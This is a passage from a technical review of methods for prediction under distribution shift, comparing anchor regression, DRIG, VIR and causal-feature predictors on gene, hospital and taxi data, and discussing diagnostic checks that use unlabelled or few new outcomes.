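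DRIG's worst-case error over the test environments fell as γ increased, but changed little once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression improved similarly but had a larger worst-case error, and group DRO did worse than both. Shen and colleagues conclude that the interventions changed variances as well as means. However, they chose the 50 test environments, out of hundreds, where least squares fitted to undisturbed cells did worst. The results show that DRIG helps when least squares fails badly, but not how much accuracy it loses in a typical environment.

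DRIG did better here than in the earlier gene experiment by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, probably because the training data included interventions on every observed gene, not just one.

Shen and colleagues also pooled the 50 test environments and gave their adaptive methods, DRIG-A and DRIG-A+, a small sample of outcomes from the pool. Both then had lower errors than every method that used only the training data. DRIG-A+ beat least squares fitted to the new sample alone, though its advantage shrank as the sample grew.

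### Patients, hospitals and taxi zones

Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. Saengkyongam and colleagues predicted it from the arterial pressure waveforms of 128 surgical patients and treated each patient as an environment. A neural network trained on simulated blood flow first turned each waveform into 140 features.

Patients differ in age and arterial stiffness, which can affect stroke volume directly. This would break the assumption that environments do not act on the outcome. The researchers therefore subtracted each patient's own averages and predicted only the variation around them. This removed all mean shifts and made the anchor regression penalty zero, so they used VIR instead, which penalises reliance on covariates whose variances and covariances differ between environments.

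VIR had a lower average error than pooled ridge regression and group DRO, whether 20 or 127 patients had recorded outcomes. With outcomes for all the training patients, it also had lower errors among the patients who were hardest to predict. To check that VIR had not simply shrunk its predictions towards zero, the paper compares the rank correlation between predicted and true values, which had a median of about 0.8 for both VIR and pooled ridge regression. But a rank correlation stays the same when all predictions shrink by the same factor, so some of the improvement may still come from shrinkage. VIR also did considerably worse with a γ chosen from training data than with the best γ for the test patients.

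In the smaller intensive-care study, Shen and colleagues predicted patients' average heart rate on the third day from 31 covariates. They trained on 784 patients and tested on 67. DRIG did better than pooled least squares, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. With so few test patients, a handful of unusual cases could have affected the ranking.

Londschien and colleagues used far more data, from 400,000 patients in nine databases in Europe, the United States and China. They kept the three databases that differed most from the rest, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, only for testing. With the other six, they trained on five and tested on the sixth. The databases differ in their monitoring equipment, prescribing policies, types of patient and missing variables, so the changes may well include shifts, new coefficients and cut arrows all at once.

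The researchers compared γ = 1 (ordinary training) with larger values, for both linear models and boosted trees. For predicting creatinine (a measure of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, a suitable γ reduced the squared error of the trees by about 1% in four databases and 3% in the children's hospital. Linear models improved by about 1–3% in three databases. Because these percentages look small, the researchers also counted how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. In several databases, anchor regression roughly doubled that number. For the children's hospital, though, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched anchor regression.

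These gains required a good choice of γ. Leaving out one database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the other three. Setting γ from the expected size of the shifts was no easier, because the best γ in linear models also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When that penalty was ten times larger, the best γ was about ten times smaller.

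The data departed from the theory in other ways. Errors varied much more between databases than with γ, so the noise was clearly not the same everywhere. Anchor regression still helped when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which do not come from outside the system because staff assign them at the end of a stay. This suggests the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, although the theorem does not explain why.

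Londschien used taxi data to test whether CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts. He trained models on 6,033,360 New York trips from July 2019, with the pickup zone as the anchor, and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020. The models predicted the logarithm of the total charge from details such as distance, duration and time of day. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall average stayed about the same. But Londschien matched the models by their average error in April, which an analyst in July 2019 could not have done.

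### Causal features against all features

The methods above keep part of the non-causal association. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the stricter approach of predicting from causes alone. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with its own environments, and sorted the features by hand using published research.

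In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are groups of people of different races. Nastl and Hardt labelled four of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some that might be effects of diabetes as well as causes, such as obesity and diet. They labelled six features as anti-causal, including high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. They trained many kinds of model on each set, about 42,000 in all.

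| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than models with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features improved the accuracy of the causal sets in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
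| Invariant risk minimisation or a similar causal method beat standard models with the arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Removing single features from the causal set changed the conclusion in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new environment, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause. Algorithms that search for causes did not help either. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

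The main objection is that some features may have been mislabelled as causal or non-causal. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three tasks in which causal features did especially badly. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many labelled non-causal had little or no change. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or hidden confounders are present.

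The causal sets were probably missing many causes, which may be a third explanation. The distribution of an outcome given only some of its causes can change when its other causes change, even if the full equation does not. The minimax theorem generally does not cover a predictor that uses only a few of the causes. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt labelled only five of 7,491 features as causal, and they acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes.

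A second objection is that the shifts were too weak. Nastl and Hardt accept this point in principle, and their simulations confirmed that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) proposes that a benchmark for causal methods should contain non-causal correlations that reverse or become much weaker in the test environment. In benchmarks with such reversals, accuracy in the training environment no longer reliably predicts accuracy in the test environment. In the 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate in both environments, which suggests that few important correlations reversed.

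Machlanski and colleagues simulate a shift that reverses which model predicts best. The outcome is ax + s·bᵀr plus noise, where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features and s is 1 in training. A model with all features predicts best when s stays at 1, but the model with only x predicts best when s changes to −1. If one reads the formula as a structural equation, however, r also causes the outcome and its effect changes sign. Under that reading, the simulation shows the damage from changing the outcome's mechanism, and the causal predictor's guarantee does not cover such changes.

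The results of Nastl and Hardt are strong evidence against assuming hard or very strong interventions by default. The theory predicts that causal features alone will predict less accurately than all features together when shifts are moderate, and the gain from anti-causal features suggests that the arrows from the outcome to its effects remained mostly intact. The study did not include anchor regression or DRIG, so it does not show that partial use of causal structure fails.

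Nastl and Hardt raise a wider doubt about causal transfer, pointing out that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California. If causal effects differ between places, the outcome's equation is not stable, and the guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG fail along with that of the causal predictor. The 16 tasks do not show how often this happens.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones. The training environments usually do not determine which features are stable, and the stable features may predict poorly in the environment that actually occurs. Both are reasons to find out what kind of change has occurred before choosing a method.

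### Before any data arrive from the new environment

An analyst can test a finished predictor against changes that have not happened yet. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search for small, plausible changes that would do the most damage:

1. Choose the variables whose mechanisms might change, and describe each change by a few parameters, such as an added constant.
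2. Limit the size of the parameters. The distributions that remain possible form the robustness set.
3. Use the training data to approximate the predictor's risk as a quadratic function of the parameters.
4. Find the parameters within the limit that give the highest risk.

For the two blood markers from earlier, the best predictor in training has coefficients of 1/3 and a risk of 0.33. If the markers shift by δ₁ and δ₂, the risk rises by (δ₁ + δ₂)²/9. Under the limit δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 4, testing one marker at a time would find a risk of at most 0.78, reached when one marker shifts by 2. The worst case is a shift of 1.41 in both markers in the same direction, which raises the risk to 1.22.

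The search relies on the parents the analyst has measured. In the running example, an analyst who does not know about H would change the distribution of X and keep that of Y given X. The predictor 2X would then appear to have a risk of 3 after any shift in X, but its real risk after a shift of 2 is 7. The quadratic approximation is meant for small changes, so it may be of little use when an intervention cuts an arrow.

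### With unlabelled data from the new environment

If the analyst has measured some of a covariate's parents, a regression of the covariate on those parents can help to distinguish the kinds of intervention. It does not require any outcomes. Suppose a drug's dose depends on weight P, which the hospital records, and severity H, which it does not:

X = P + H + εX,

where all three terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

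| Change in the new hospital | Slope of dose on weight | Average dose | Variance around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Every dose raised by 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra random variation with variance 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Response to weight halved | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Dose drawn at random with variance 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dose set to weight plus a random draw with variance 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

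A noise intervention leaves the slope unchanged, a mechanism change alters it, and a hard intervention sets it to zero. With 200 patients, the standard error of the slope is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish slopes of 1, 0.5 and 0. A parent with a weak effect requires much more data. A slope of 0.1 would be three standard errors from zero with about 1,800 patients.

In the last row, the new protocol still follows weight but ignores severity, and the check does not detect this because the unlabelled data are the same as if nothing had changed. A stable slope therefore shows only that the arrows from the measured parents are still present. If Y = X + 2H + εY as before, the best predictor at the old hospital is 2X − P, which has a risk of 3 there and 7 at the new hospital, where the causal predictor has a risk of 5.

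A changed slope can also be misleading. If the new hospital's scales are less precise, the slope on recorded weight falls even though the doctors dose as before. The same can happen if heavier patients were more severely ill at the old hospital but are not at the new one. The check also cannot detect a change in the outcome's equation, because it does not use the outcome.

### With a few outcomes

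When some outcomes are available, the analyst can include Y in the earlier check for added noise, which compares second moments with those of a reference environment. For the protocol in the last row, the variance of Y falls from 12 to 8, so added noise cannot be the only change.

This check can miss a cut arrow if other things change too. If the random part of the dose had a variance of 6 instead of 2, and the outcomes at the new hospital also had extra independent noise with a variance of at least 1, the difference between the two matrices of second moments would have no negative eigenvalue. The data would then be consistent with added noise, even though the dose no longer depended on severity.

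In small samples, a negative eigenvalue may also arise by chance, so the analyst should check how much it varies across resamples of the patients. A method can still be useful when its assumption fails. In Shen and colleagues' heart-rate study, none of the four regions was a valid reference environment, yet DRIG predicted best.

A more direct approach is to test several predictors on the new outcomes. In the dosing example, 2X − P has a risk of 3 if the old policy continues and 7 under the new protocol, while the causal predictor has a risk of 5 in both cases. If the noise is normal, comparing their errors on 30 patients would identify the better one more than nine times in ten.

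Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues study this approach for linear regression. The analyst uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to list feature sets that might be stable, then trains one predictor on each set with the old data. Their procedure first fits a regression to half of the new outcomes and discards any predictor that is too far from it. If none remain, it returns the new regression, which protects against old data that would make the predictor worse. Otherwise it uses the other half of the outcomes to combine the remaining predictors, and repeatedly drops those that differ too much from the combination.

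They prove that the procedure can match the best predictor on the list if that predictor's risk is lower than every other's by at least about log(m)/n, where m is the number of predictors and n the number of new outcomes. The result also requires enough old data, and the covariates must not differ too much between the environments. When the gap in risk is smaller, no procedure can reliably gain the full advantage of the better predictor. Larger shifts usually produce larger gaps, so new outcomes are most useful when choosing the wrong predictor would greatly increase the risk.

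An analyst can compare errors without knowing about H, and the comparison also reflects any change in the outcome's equation. However, it measures only the combined effect of all the changes. A predictor may do well because two changes offset each other, and may fail when the hospital reverses one of them. The outcomes must also come from patients treated under the policy under which the predictor will be used. If the hospital introduces its new dosing protocol a month after these outcomes are recorded, they cannot show how the predictor will perform under it.
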